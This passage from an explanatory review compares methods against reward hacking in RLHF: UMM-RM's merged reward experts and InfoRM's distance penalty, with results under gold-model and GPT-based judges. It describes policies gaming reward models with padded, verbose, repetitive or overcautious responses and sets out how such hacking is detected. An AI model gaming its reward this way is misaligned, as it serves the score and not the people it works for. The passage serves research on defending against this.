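Averaging experts' parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. If one expert computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x), their average output at x = 2 is 1, but averaging their coefficients of 1 and −1 gives zero, so the merged expert always outputs 0. UMM-RM's experts start as identical copies, which probably keeps them similar enough for merging to work better than in this example. Fu and Xue describe merging as an approximation inspired by ensembles and don't guarantee its benefits.

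They trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With an ordinary reward model built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, it reached a higher peak and then declined, but ended well above the ordinary model's score. UMM-RM with four or six active specialists also generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models.

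It is less clear that merging is responsible. With four active specialists, the merged model reached high gold scores sooner than the unmerged one and then levelled off. With six, the merged model peaked higher and then declined, while the unmerged model's gold score generally kept rising. The shared expert's weight had a clearer effect. At 0.1, the policy hacked the reward late in training. At 0.9, the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings. A weight of 0.5 gave the best final score, while 0.75 gave the highest peak.

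The gold model was trained on the same preference data as UMM-RM, so it may reward some of the same mistakes. Results were more mixed with GPT-4.1 nano, a judge that was not part of that training. Under this judge, the UMM-RM policy with six active specialists won 22.0 per cent of comparisons against the policy trained on an ensemble's mean score and lost 17.6 per cent, and the rest were ties. With four active specialists, it won only 11.8 per cent and lost 17.1 per cent, although its gold score had been higher than the ensemble policy's.

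The accuracy tests are hard to interpret because the ordinary models did so badly. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary TinyLlama model scored 44.6 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while UMM-RM scored up to 57.6 per cent.

Merging also removes the differences between experts. The final model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but developers can no longer use disagreement between experts to find suspicious responses. Averaging the experts is also unlikely to remove errors they share, because they all start from the same weights and learn from the same comparisons.

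### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that account for how far a response is from the training data. Such a method could flag the padded joke even though every expert scores it highly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures this distance in the features of a reward model called InfoRM.

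InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a random vector s, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance a network predicts. A second network computes the reward from s. The training objective combines accuracy at predicting people's choices with a penalty on the KL divergence between the distribution of s and a standard normal distribution. Keeping information about a response increases this penalty, which encourages the model to drop features that don't help predict preferences. However, if annotators consistently favour a superficial feature, it helps predict their preferences, so the model can still keep it.

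Miao and colleagues then collect responses from the supervised model, the policy's starting point, and calculate the mean m and covariance matrix C of their vectors. A new response's Mahalanobis distance and effective reward are

D = √((s − m)ᵀC⁻¹(s − m))

effective reward = r − γD

A deviation adds more to the distance when the supervised model's responses vary little in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 2 in the first gives a distance of 2, while a shift of 1 in the second gives a distance of 10. Suppose the original joke has a reward of 0.8 and a distance of 1, and the padded joke has a reward of 2.8 and a distance of 6. With γ at 0.5, their effective rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, so the original scores higher.

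Like the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*, this method doesn't need the experts to disagree, but it measures distance from the policy's earlier responses instead of coverage by the training comparisons.

The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-target, verbose or repetitive. The hacked responses had much larger distances in InfoRM's features than normal ones. Miao and colleagues also track the share of responses that are statistical outliers. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply as hacking appeared, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

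For Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 compared the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty against several alternatives. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that this policy won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Alternative | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8 to 10.9 | 65.8 to 6.4 |
| Ensemble minimum | 45.5 to 16.7 | 51.3 to 14.9 |
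| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0 to 13.0 | 30.0 to 24.2 |
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2 to 24.2 | 39.2 to 16.3 |

Most of the advantage on helpfulness comes from InfoRM, since adding the distance penalty changes little. The penalty matters more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and the penalty shortened them further. This is evidence that both help against the kind of length error in the padded joke.

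The method would not transfer directly to PRISM. When Miao and colleagues examined an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Measuring distance in PRISM's frozen features might therefore flag many harmless responses, so developers would probably have to train a compressed representation first.

The tests also cover only the kinds of hacking that GPT-4 was told to recognise. A false claim in the supervised model's usual style could have a high reward and a small distance, especially if the compressed vector contains no information about whether the claim is true. The outlier rate is weak evidence that the penalty works, because the penalty directly discourages outliers in the same features. GPT-4's comparisons of the responses are better evidence.

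Distance also doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. Miao and colleagues found that normal responses stayed close to the supervised model's after training, so the penalty did little harm in their experiments. But if a policy learned to write a much funnier joke than the supervised model ever produced, that joke could be as far from the supervised model's responses as the padded joke is.
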